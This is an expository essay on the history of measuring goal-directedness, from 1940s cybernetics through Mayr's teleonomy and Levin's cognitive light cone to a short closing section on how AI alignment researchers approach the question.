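# Measuring goal-directedness: cybernetics, teleonomy and the cognitive light cone

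## Purpose as behaviour corrected by feedback

Goal-directedness is the property of behaving so as to bring about a particular outcome, whether or not the system has a mind. A falcon that adjusts its flight as its prey dodges is goal-directed, and many writers on the subject would say the same of a heat-seeking missile. Teleology, which explains a thing or process by the end it serves, is a much older idea, and arguments about it still tend to start from Aristotle. Since the 1940s, engineers, biologists and philosophers have tried to explain what goal-directedness is without assuming a mind, and some have tried to measure it. More recently, writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have taken up the same question.

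By the 1940s many scientists thought teleology disreputable because it seemed to put causes after their effects. If a cat runs because of the mouse it is going to catch, the supposed cause of the running comes after the running itself, and if the mouse gets away, it never happens at all. Many scientists dropped the vocabulary of purpose, but they still had to explain goal-directed behaviour in animals, and engineers were by then building torpedoes that steered themselves towards a target.

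Discussions of goals conflate three questions that are better kept separate: whether a system has a goal, what that goal is, and how strongly, or on what scale, the system pursues it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later proposed the intentional stance, the policy of attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Under this policy, a chess program has the goal of winning if assuming so helps an opponent predict its moves, regardless of how the program works internally.

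### The 1943 classification

The best-known early attempt grew out of military research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state of affairs and the intended one. Wiener and Bigelow wrote up the idea with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a seven-page essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

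Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow begin *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with a "behavioristic" method, which studies an object's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output relates to its input, meaning any outside event that modifies the object. The method ignores materials and internal structure, which lets them classify machines and animals together. They grant that the two differ deeply on the inside, since organisms are made mainly of colloids and machines mainly of metal.

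They first sort behaviour by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for its own output. The flight of a thrown stone is passive, and so is the soaring of a bird, which controls energy that stays outside it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classes active behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and as random if not. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. In the paper's examples, a roulette wheel is purposeless by design. A clock has a designer with a purpose and runs in good order, but it does not move towards a final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but it can also fire at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism differs, the paper argues, because its purpose is intrinsic to the way it performs.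 Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this sort.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The weak spot is "may be interpreted", and the paper admits that its definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept of purpose because it is useful. It defends the concept with the example of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, and the movements follow without the person ordering certain muscles to contract by certain amounts. The paper calls this a physiological fact. Perhaps it is, but it is odd support for a method that has just ruled out looking inside the object, and it doesn't help an observer decide whether an unfamiliar machine is purposeful.

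Rosenblueth and colleagues then divide purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. By "feedback" they mean negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal state drives behaviour that shrinks the gap. Engineers already used the word more broadly, for any return of output energy as input, as in some amplifiers, where the returning signal adds to the original one. Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful behaviour "teleological" only when it is controlled by negative feedback.

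A toilet tank shows how the loop works. When the water drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve. Water flows in and lifts the float, which shuts the valve. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of such devices, explains that present causes have present effects, only in a circle, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. This account is probably the most useful thing feedback gave teleology, but it is less clear that it was the argument made in 1943. Rosenblueth and his co-authors wrote that purposefulness was "quite independent of causality, initial or final", which Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, calls very odd. He doubts the circular reading because the remark covers all purposeful behaviour, including behaviour without a feedback loop. He thinks it more likely that they assigned causes to the study of a system's insides and purposes to the study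 of its behaviour, so that the question of a backward cause could not come up.

The paper states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but a few lines later it describes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly so fast that no nerve impulse could travel from its eye to its muscles in time to correct the strike. Nahas resolves this tension by distinguishing two meanings of feedback: a signal from the goal that merely starts the behaviour, and signals that go on adjusting it. The frog saw the fly before it struck, so it had feedback in the first, weaker sense.

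That more or less covers the frog, although a signal that only sets off a movement is not a margin of error, and so is not negative feedback as the paper defines it. It does not cover another of the paper's examples, a machine that is set to hit a luminous object but cannot detect light. Whoever aimed the machine got a signal from the lamp, but the machine never does. The paper's own examples therefore show that feedback is one way of pursuing a goal and cannot be the test for having one. The biologist Ernst Mayr later rejected feedback as the criterion.

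The last division is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, without predicting. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because smell gives it only spatial information, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order, since it must foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. Using a sling or a bow requires still higher orders. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot reach the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

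These orders are the only graded element in the scheme, which the biologist Michael Levin later reused in building his own scale. Every other distinction is yes or no. The orders are sketchy as a measurement, because there is no rule for counting them and no explanation of exactly what shooting a bow adds to throwing a stone. They also grade how hard a prediction is rather than how strongly an animal pursues its goal, so a starving cat and a bored one both make a first-order prediction.

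### Correction and overcorrection

Suppose a system with negative feedback starts 10 units from its goal and, at each step, corrects a fraction *k* of the remaining error. Each step multiplies the error by (1 − *k*), so after *n* steps the error is 10 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ.

| *k* | Error at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | closes in smoothly |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | arrives in one step |
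| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | swings ever wider |

The correction always points towards the goal, but when *k* is above 2 it is so large that the system ends up further away than before, on the other side. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that behaves this way. It chases a moving light, overshoots, gets an even stronger signal turning it back, overshoots by more, and misses. Their explanation involves more than the table shows, because real feedback takes time to act. They write that without enough damping, the feedback turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

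They then compare the machine with a patient whose cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is diseased. At rest the patient shows no obvious disturbance. Asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the patient moves the hand in swings that grow as the glass approaches, and the water spills. From this they tentatively suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms of purposeful movement, a specific hypothesis that physiologists could test whether or not they accepted the paper's definitions. Wiener came to the comparison through engineering. According to Nahas, who draws on Wiener's own account, he asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot and oscillate when they tried to pick up something like a pencil, and Rosenblueth immediately answered that there was one, purpose tremor.

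The table gives reason not to treat *k* as the missing measure of how strongly a system pursues its goal. A system with *k* = 2.5 reacts five times as hard as one with *k* = 0.5 but never reaches the goal. It is unclear whether such a system should count as goal-directed, since its mechanism suggests that it should and its results suggest that it should not. Later theorists in this tradition knew that not every goal-directed system holds its goal state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* reports that they required only oscillation around the goal or a gradual approach to it. An oscillation that widens at every step technically meets this condition, even though it carries the system further and further from the goal. Those theorists relied mainly on two other signs: persistence, which concerns recovery from disturbance, and plasticity, which concerns the variety of routes to a goal.

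### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor examined the 1943 definitions and found fault with most of them. He observed that if behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a perfectly static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also noted that the 1943 paper uses "correlation" once, in the definition of a goal, and never defines it. He took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation.

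A definition that loose is very easy to satisfy. Nahas reports two of Taylor's counterexamples. A roulette wheel is an emblem of purposelessness, but with a weight on it, it tends to reach a particular final condition. A clock that breaks down at midnight on the first of January reaches a definite correlation in time with the new year. Both are purposeful by the definition, though nobody would call the clock purposeful.

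Rosenblueth and Wiener replied within the year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), and were plainly irritated. After listing the things Taylor disliked, they remarked that there seemed to be little in the original paper to which he did not "emphatically object". But they accepted the roulette wheel counterexample as a case of purpose. Nahas notes that they revised the classification to admit purposeful behaviour that is passive, and gave a compass needle and the weighted roulette as examples. This is consistent, but if a needle swinging north has a purpose, it is hard to see what excludes a pendulum coming to rest, which Bedau offers as a plain example of a system without a goal.

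They held to their main point, that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without speculation about what sort of thing is acting. Their best example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. For the man on the road, it would surely make none.

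A critic can accept all that and still deny that the car itself has a purpose. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. Nahas agrees, arguing that the torpedo's goal belongs to whoever built or launched it and that a theory based only on behaviour cannot mark the difference. Tugby (2024) gives a good reply in *The property of goal-directedness*. Grounding a machine's goal in its designer's intentions explains one teleological notion by means of another, which does not help a reductive theory. He also cites an example from the 1950 exchange, a weapon whose organisation directs it to kill innocent people although its designer did not intend this. Studying that weapon would show where it is heading better than studying its designer's intentions would. Jonas may still be right that nothing matters to a torpedo, but that is a separate question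 from what it is homing on.

### When there is nothing to home on

Rosenblueth and his colleagues wrote of "signals from the goal", a phrase that causes more trouble than any of the vague ones, because signals need a source and the goal may not exist. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had noticed the difficulty in 1918. In a passage that Nahas quotes, he points out that an organism hunting for a pin is not looking for any particular pin, and can carry on hunting when there is no pin to find. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler used the problem of the missing goal-object to argue against the feedback account. A knight who spends his life looking for the Holy Grail is clearly goal-directed, but if there is no Grail, no signal can come from it, and there is no object with which he could reach a correlation.

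Tugby discusses a second case of Scheffler's, from a 1963 book, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat is obviously after something, but its behaviour fits more than one goal, and it never reaches a goal that would show which one it had. Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared doesn't settle the question either. The cat would pounce on a mouse, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if someone put one down, even though it wasn't crouching there for cream. Tugby adds that the test can also fail in the other direction. If the owner always produced salmon when a mouse emerged, the cat would never catch the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one.

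The most promising answer is that the signal need not come from the goal. A thermostat receives no signal from the temperature it is working towards. It compares a reading of the room with its set point, which is the state that a feedback system works to reach or keep. The set point is a setting in the device. Feedback can use an internal representation in the same way. The knight compares each cup he finds with a description of the Grail, registers a mismatch and rides on. He can do this even if the Grail doesn't exist, and the description also determines which goal he has. The same is true of the cat, if something in its head stands for a mouse and not for cream.

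Accepting this proposal means giving up much of the 1943 programme, because a representation is part of a system's internal organisation, which the behaviouristic method set out to ignore. Tugby, who traces versions of the proposal to work from 1979 and 1986, also doubts that simple goal-directed systems can literally have inner representations. A homing torpedo could steer by sound just by keeping the noise equal on its left and right sides. Its set point would then be a difference of zero, and nothing inside it would represent a ship.

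## Mayr's teleonomy, and measures of persistence and plasticity

A ball in a bowl is a harder case than a torpedo. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slope, and rolls back after a nudge. A bacterium swimming towards sugar also gets there from many starting points and recovers when a current pushes it aside. Nearly everyone would say that the bacterium has a goal and the ball does not, but describing where they go doesn't show why. Ernst Mayr looked for the answer inside the system, in whatever starts and steers the behaviour. Other writers studied the behaviour itself and asked how strongly it tends towards the goal, which may at least be measurable.

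### Mayr's classification

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for all end-directed systems. The psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in much the same way about twenty years earlier. Pittendrigh complained that biologists of the time would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. With the new word, they could say that the behaviour had an end without implying that the end caused it. He never defined the word strictly, and other biologists soon used it for different things.

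In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) built on a 1974 essay to give "teleonomy" a narrower meaning and distinguish it from other things that people had called teleological. A teleomatic process, such as the cooling of a red-hot piece of iron to the temperature of its surroundings, reaches an end state through natural law alone and has no goal. A teleonomic process owes its goal-directedness to a program, which Mayr defines as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. Mayr thinks "teleological" is the wrong word for adapted features, such as the valves that keep blood flowing one way through the veins, because they are static and natural selection produced them without aiming at them. He also discusses cosmic teleology, the supposed tendency of the whole world towards perfection, but denies that it exists.

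Mayr's 1974 essay compares two sentences about the wood thrush, a North American songbird. In one, the thrush migrates in autumn in order to escape the bad weather and food shortages of the north. In the other, it migrates "and thereby escapes" them. Mayr objected that the second wording, though it sounds more respectable, leaves out why the bird migrates: a program governs the migration. The program is material and was in the thrush before it set out, so the coming winter does not have to act on the bird in advance. This also solves Scheffler's problem of the missing goal-object, because a thrush can set off for a forest that no longer exists.

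Mayr called a program closed if the DNA contains its complete instructions, as he thought was true of most insect instincts. An open program can also incorporate information from experience. A gosling hatches with a program for following a parent, but it learns what to follow from what it sees early in life, which may not be a goose. Mayr also described "somatic" programs, which form in the body during development under genetic control. When a turkey displays to a hen, a program in its nervous system directs its movements, rather than its DNA.

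Mayr knew the 1943 paper and thought it put the emphasis in the wrong place. He accepted that negative feedback is common in living things and keeps a growing embryo on course. But in a passage from his 1988 book, reproduced in Junger's (1993) *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, he argued that feedback only makes goal-seeking more precise, and that the characteristic feature of goal-seeking is the mechanism that initiates it. In his examples, the person who sets the thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and the naval officer who releases the torpedo determines which ship it heads for and when.

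That is a fair argument against treating feedback as the source of a goal, but the examples are strange for Mayr to use. The householder and the officer are outside the device, and neither is a program in it. If a thermostat gets its goal from whoever set it, then a thrush presumably gets its goal from natural selection. Mayr could not accept that, because he denied that selection has goals.

### What counts as a program

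Mayr's account depends on the word "program", which he insisted in 1992 was not a figure of speech. He wrote that there was a "strict equivalence" between the programs of information theorists and those of biologists, but when Mayr (2004) reused the passage, he softened this to "a great deal of equivalence". Both times, he also admitted that biologists infer a program's existence from the behaviour, and that they knew too little about the molecular basis of these programs to say much more than that the programs are at least partly innate. This reasoning is nearly circular. A biologist sees thrushes migrate, infers a migration program, and then cites the program as the reason for calling the migration goal-directed. To avoid the circularity, biologists would have to identify the program independently of the behaviour.

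Peluffo (2015), in *The "Genetic Program"*, traces the metaphor to two papers of 1961, one by Mayr and one by the molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod. Jacob promoted it for years, yet in 1979 he told a French interviewer that biologists did not know at all what language the program was in. Peluffo also reports objections from Evelyn Fox Keller, who argued that one could equally see the cell as the program and the DNA as data, and from Susan Oyama, who stressed the role of the environment. Both sides accept that something about a thrush's egg makes it grow into a thrush, but they disagree about whether that something is a separate set of instructions. If it isn't, then saying that an organism owes its goal-directedness to a program only means that it owes it to the way it is built. That would not distinguish the organism from the ball in the bowl, whose path also depends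 on how the bowl was built.

Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, goes further and argues that laws of nature would count as programs too. Gravity controls a process and leads it towards an end, so it fits Mayr's definition if one leaves out "coded or prearranged information", a phrase whose meaning Hulswit finds far from obvious. But the definition depends on that phrase, and Mayr had at least a partial answer. Programs are highly specific and often unique, whereas every lump of uranium decays by the same law. A thrush's egg and a duck's egg develop into different birds even in the same incubator. This distinguishes DNA from a law of nature well enough, but it is less clear that it distinguishes DNA from the shape of a particular bowl.

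Mayr changed his mind about designed machines. In 1961, as Junger's extracts show, he counted a programmed computer among the individuals that can act purposefully. MacNeill (2006), in *Teleological and Teleonomic*, lists the conclusions of Mayr's 1974 essay, which confine programmed behaviour to organisms "(and man-made machines)". That essay even included loaded dice, much as Rosenblueth and Wiener had included the weighted roulette wheel. By 1992 Mayr considered human artefacts "only analogs", because truly teleonomic activity depends on having a program. That requirement excludes the dice but hardly excludes the computer. In 2004 he excluded the computer as well, by requiring an "evolved program" in the definition and a genetic program a page later.

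Yet in the same 2004 chapter Mayr repeats that the origin of a program is "quite irrelevant for its definition". He had been even firmer in his 1988 book, where he said a process would be teleonomic whether its program came from a single lucky mutation or from learning. He can't consistently hold this and also count only evolved programs. The guidance software of a missile qualifies if origins don't matter. But if only evolved programs count, a robot thrush running a perfect copy of a real thrush's program would have no goal, even though it flew the same route for what looks like the same reason.

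## Levin's cognitive light cone as a scale of goals

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, would say the robot thrush has the same goal as the real one. He studies how cells use electrical signals to build and repair bodies, and he thinks that neither a system's origin nor its material settles whether it has goals. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) proposes a framework, TAME, for asking how much and what kind of cognition a system has, which he thinks is a better question than whether it has goals. The property of goals that interests him most is their size, meaning how far away in space and time an outcome can be while the system still works towards it.

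### From a ladder to a cone

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin says he builds on Rosenblueth and colleagues, Mayr, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel. He keeps this tradition's two signs of a goal, plasticity and persistence. Mayr's last definition fits Levin's approach poorly, however, because it covers only evolved programs.

Levin drew on the 1943 paper before TAME. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) included a scale that ranks activities by how purposive they are, and credited it as "modified after" the 1943 classification. He changed the classification substantially, turning mostly yes-or-no divisions into a continuum from the simplest mechanisms to complex thought.

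The same 2019 paper introduced the cognitive light cone, a diagram for comparing agents of any kind. The vertical axis is time, with the agent's present in the middle, the future above and the past below. The horizontal axis stands for all three dimensions of space. Levin draws a boundary around the events that an agent can deal with. He places three animals on the diagram.

| Agent | Memory | Looking ahead | Distance |
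|---|---|---|---|
| Tick | very little | very little | whatever is right next to it |
| Dog | significant | less than two weeks | nearby, not several miles away |
| Human | about 100 years | decades | sometimes the whole planet or beyond |

Levin cites no experiment for the dog's two-week limit, and elsewhere in the same paper he gives the limit as next month and the next town. In 2022 he wrote that a rat cannot effectively care about what will happen in the next town in two months. These values are best read as illustrations, because taken strictly they would allow a rat to plan further ahead than a dog, which Levin presumably didn't mean.

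Levin's cone takes its name from relativity but has a different shape. A physical light cone is a single point at the present and widens towards the past and the future, because light travels farther in more time. Levin's figure is widest at the present and narrows in both directions, because memory and prediction become less reliable further from the present.

Levin has also changed what the cone's boundary encloses. In 2019 it enclosed the most distant events that a system "can measure and attempts to regulate". In 2022 he wrote that it shows the size of the goals an agent can represent and work towards, not how far the agent can sense or act. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, keeps the later definition and describes the cone as the scale of the goals on which an agent can expend energy.

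The change was probably an improvement, because one of his 2019 examples was people who worry about the fate of the Sun, and nobody can measure an event billions of years away. But the newer boundary is harder to find. An experimenter can test the range of a dog's hearing by making noises further and further away, but has to know what the dog's goals are before measuring their size. The lower half of the diagram, which represents the past, also makes less sense than it did. Memories belong in a region of events that a system can access, but goals can't lie in the past. Levin still counts a longer memory as a mark of a larger agent, which may be right, but the length of a memory doesn't measure the size of a goal.

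### Thermostats, stress and persuasion

The smallest cones belong to systems that only hold a variable steady. Levin calls simple circuits of this kind, such as a thermostat, the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He defends the idea that a thermostat has goals, which some people find absurd, by arguing that human goals evolved from something and that tracing them back far enough must lead to a version so simple that it looks like mere physics.

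Levin does not attribute goals to everything. A thermos flask keeps hot things hot and cold things cold, but supposing that it knows which to do doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour or build a better flask. Whether such a supposition helps is a sensible test, and it would also exclude a ball in a bowl, since gravity and the shape of the bowl are enough to predict where the ball will go. Yet Levin also writes that a kind of minimal goal-directedness "permeates all of physics", a less useful claim that would include the ball.

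Levin defines stress as a system's response to the difference between its current state and its set point. In a thermostat, this is the error signal of a feedback loop. He proposes that the kinds of thing that can stress an agent reveal the size of its goals. His examples, in order of increasing scale, include a local glucose level, a limb that is too short, a rival on one's territory, and global inequality. He also suggests that stress helps small agents combine into larger ones. If an organ is developing in the wrong place, its cells release stress signals that neighbouring cells cannot tell from their own. The neighbours can then lower their own stress by letting the organ move, although they have no information about where it should go.

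TAME's second scale, which Levin calls the axis of persuadability, orders systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. To change what a mechanical clock does, someone has to alter its parts. Someone who knows how to change a thermostat's set point can control it without understanding the furnace. A trainer can change an animal's behaviour with rewards and punishments while knowing nothing about its brain, and a person may act differently after hearing a good argument. Levin gives the example of pigeons, which researchers have trained to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Getting a pigeon to do this by controlling its neurons one by one would be hopelessly difficult.

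A system's place on this axis depends on how much prediction and control an experimenter gets for the effort and knowledge put in. Levin presents this as a version of Dennett's intentional stance, and he accepts that a system's place depends partly on the observer. It could become a real measurement for a particular task if experimenters agreed on how to count effort and control. It would still not measure the cone, because a fanatic with a plan for all of humanity has enormous goals but may be impossible to persuade of anything.

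### Faces, heads and tumours

Levin's main evidence comes from bodies that build or repair themselves, where he takes the set point to be an anatomy. In 2012 he and two colleagues disrupted a proton pump in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, which altered the voltage across the cells' membranes. The tadpoles developed various facial defects. The researchers tracked the positions of facial landmarks as the animals grew and found that some of the defects corrected themselves before metamorphosis. As Levin describes it, the eyes and jaws move along unnatural paths and stop only when the face is right. This is good evidence of plasticity, because a displaced eye would stay displaced if development were a fixed series of movements.

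The correction has limits. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) exposed some embryos to thioridazine and others to ivermectin, moved them to clean water, and compared their faces with those of untreated tadpoles at two later stages. In the thioridazine group, eye shape and mouth angle were abnormal at the first stage and normal by the second, though parts of the lower jaw still differed slightly from those of the controls. The ivermectin group got worse. Their eye shape was normal at the first stage but abnormal at the second, their mouths narrowed further, and one of the jaw cartilages deteriorated in every animal.

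If the tadpoles have a set point for a correct face, something stopped the ivermectin group from reaching it. These tadpoles may have failed to detect that their faces were wrong, had the wrong set point, or been unable to remodel the tissue. Jones and colleagues found that genes involved in tissue remodelling became slightly more active only in the groups that were correcting themselves. That suggests remodelling never started in the ivermectin group, but a fault in detection or in the set point would have had the same effect. Ivermectin also opens chloride channels, and *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a review of flatworm research, reports that under some conditions it makes the worms grow a second head. The drug may have altered the tadpoles' set point too, but Jones and colleagues measured cartilage, muscle, nerves and gene activity, not voltage.

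The flatworm experiments come much closer to showing a set point that researchers can read and rewrite. Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the middle pieces in octanol for the first few days (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017). Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells share their electrical state. Of almost 600 pieces, 25% grew into worms with a head at each end and 72% into worms that looked normal.

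The team then cut the worms again in plain water, long after the drug had washed out. All 100 of the two-headed worms they tested grew two heads again, and 23% of 155 normal-looking worms also grew two heads. The normal-looking worms had ordinary anatomy, ordinary activity in the head and tail genes that the team checked, and stem cells in the usual places. But a dye showed that those that later grew two heads had a region at the tail end with a voltage like that of a head.

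Durant and colleagues also reversed the change. They cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that makes the voltage across cell membranes more negative. Of these worms, 34% grew back with one head and continued to do so through at least four more rounds of cutting. Every untreated worm in the comparison group stayed two-headed.

This partly answers the complaint that biologists infer Mayr's programs from the behaviour those programs are supposed to explain. The researchers found a physical difference before the worm regrew, then changed the outcome by changing the voltage. However, the dye reached only the outer layers of cells, so the pattern may be a sign of something deeper. The normal-looking worms also don't behave as if they had a new set point, which should produce a consistent result. When cut, they grow two heads about a quarter of the time, and neighbouring fragments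 of the same worm can turn out differently. Durant and colleagues suggest that the treatment broke down a memory that normally limits such randomness, which sounds more like a damaged set point than an edited one. The two-headed worms are a better example of an edited set point, because they regrow two heads every time.

It's also possible that the voltage pattern stores much less than a plan of a worm. The planarian review reports that the drug Durant and colleagues used to restore single heads makes ordinary fragments grow no head at all. A simple local rule, in which an end grows a head at one voltage but not at another, might account for zero, one and two heads. In any case, the experiment changes which body the cells build, but a two-headed worm is not a noticeably bigger goal than a one-headed worm.

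Levin explains cancer as a shrinking of the cone, and so as a change in the scale of a cell's goals. On his account, a healthy cell is electrically connected to its neighbours and helps to maintain an organ for decades. A cancer cell has lost those connections, treats the rest of the body as its environment, and may kill its host and itself within a year. He adds that cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones, because both look after a self, though the healthy cell's self is as large as the body.

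The theory predicts that a change in the electrical state of cells could start or prevent tumour-like behaviour without any change in their genes, and Levin reports experiments that found both effects. In genetically normal tadpoles, reducing the voltage difference across the membranes of one group of cells made normal pigment cells behave like a spreading melanoma. In other experiments, increasing the voltage difference stopped human cancer genes from producing the tumours they normally cause. This is good evidence that cancer depends on more than damaged genes. But the experimenters observed where cells went and whether tumours formed, and the shrinking of a goal is Levin's interpretation of those results. Chance determines which tadpoles are affected, but within any one tadpole either all the pigment cells convert or none do. This fits Levin's interpretation poorly, because if each cell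 had shrunk to a self of its own, one might expect the cells to convert separately. Levin could answer that the cells act as a group first and separately afterwards.

### What the scale can rank

Levin calls the cone "semi-quantitative". Its axes could carry ordinary units, such as metres and years, but neither the 2019 nor the 2022 paper gives a procedure for finding an agent's boundary or a rule for combining distance and time into one size. The choice of rule can change which agent has the larger goals. Suppose agent A can work towards outcomes up to 10 metres away and one day ahead, and agent B towards outcomes up to 1 metre away and 100 days ahead. Multiplying distance by time gives 10 for A and 100 for B, so B has the larger goals. But the horizontal axis stands for three dimensions, and if we cube the distance first, A scores 1,000 and B still scores 100. Without a rule, one cone is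 clearly larger than another only if it contains the other. This might not be a problem for Levin, since he denies that agents can be ranked on a single ladder.

Experimenters could measure parts of the diagram. For example, they could reward a dog after longer and longer delays and note when the reward stops affecting its behavior. The result would apply only to that dog and that task, and it would be a minimum estimate of the dog's horizon, because a better trainer might get a higher figure.

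Migratory animals are harder to place on Levin's scale. A wood thrush sets off in autumn for a forest that is weeks of flying away. If the forest is its goal, its cone is far larger than the one Levin gives the dog. Levin could reply that the thrush does not represent the forest and only follows its program from one stage to the next. The size of its cone would then depend on what the thrush represents, and the diagram does not include a test for that. Simple machines are also hard to place. A thermostat that controls the temperature of a stadium works on a far larger space than a tick does, but Levin would be unlikely to call it the more sophisticated agent.

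Some goals have no obvious place on the axes. Levin describes planarians whose heads burst when researchers put them in water containing barium, which blocks channels that their cells need. The worms then changed the activity of a fairly small number of genes and grew new heads that could tolerate barium. He regards this as problem-solving in a space of possible gene activities. That view may be fruitful, but distances in such a space are not measured in metres. A mathematician's goal of proving a theorem is just as hard to plot.

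The size of an agent's goals also doesn't show how well it pursues them. A person can work for world peace all their life and make no difference to it, while a bacterium finds sugar quite reliably. Levin treats this separately, defining intelligence as competence at reaching good regions of a space without getting stuck. In his example, a dog has to move away from food on the other side of a fence before it can go round and reach it. An experimenter could measure how far the dog is willing to go in the wrong direction, but this would not measure how big its goals are.

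### Whose goals they are

Many philosophers of biology would object to giving a thermostat any place on Levin's scale. If a thermostat fails to keep a room warm, only the people in the room are affected, but a cell that fails to control its own chemistry dies. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) argues that the tendency to return to a preferred state is too permissive a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. On this view, they differ in where the standard of success comes from. A user or designer gives the thermostat its function, whereas the parts of an organism have functions because they help to maintain the whole, which in turn maintains them.

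Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground goals in self-maintenance in much the same way. A heart has a job it can fail at because the other organs depend on the blood it pumps, and it depends on them. The paper extends the idea to behaviour through habits, which grow stronger with use and come to depend on one another, so that an action can succeed or fail by the standards of the animal's own way of life. This is probably the strongest objection to Levin's scale, because even a perfectly precise measure of goal size would not separate goals that matter to the system from goals that matter only to its owner.

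Levin replies that nobody can say where one kind of system stops and the other begins. He asks whether fish really care about anything, or single cells, or mitochondria, which were once independent organisms. He then imagines a series of hybrids, from a human brain with a few electronic parts (95% human, 5% robot) to a robot with some cultured human brain cells (5% human, 95% robot). Engineers could build any mixture in between, and he sees no percentage at which true caring would begin.

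The hybrids make a sharp line look implausible, but two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as orange and red do. Levin's opponents would ask which parts keep the whole system going, rather than how much of it is made of living cells. A person with a pacemaker still maintains the body that powers the healing, eating and breathing they depend on. A robot whose brain cells survive only because a technician feeds them does not maintain itself in this way, however many cells it has. The answer to the opponents' question can also be a matter of degree, and López-Díaz and Gershenson themselves reject an all-or-nothing view of agency, so Levin could be right that agency comes in degrees and still be using the wrong scale.

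Self-maintenance has its own difficulties, however, as Levin's flatworms show. A normal-looking worm from the octanol experiment lives well with one head, but if cut, it may grow two and live with those as well. Survival therefore doesn't explain why regrowth stops at two heads in one worm and at one in another. A stored set point might explain it, even if no part of the worm cares how many heads it grows.

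## What AI alignment writers borrow and what they reject

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous assume that it will pursue goals, perhaps ones its makers did not intend. Alignment writers therefore want to know whether a system has goals and how strongly it pursues them, ideally before anyone relies on it.

AI alignment writers have built their main measures of goal-directedness without much help from biology. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) both cite Dennett's work on the intentional stance, but neither cites the 1943 paper, Mayr or Levin. Other alignment writers credit the older tradition, and some have reached similar ideas from different starting points.

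### Debts and parallels

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with making purpose something that engineers could build. But he argues that feedback is only part of agency. It explains how a system closes in on a target it already has, but not which of several targets it should pursue or whether it should act at all. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The assistant might understand all three and still fail by interrupting for the wrong one, a problem a thermostat doesn't have because it has only one set point.

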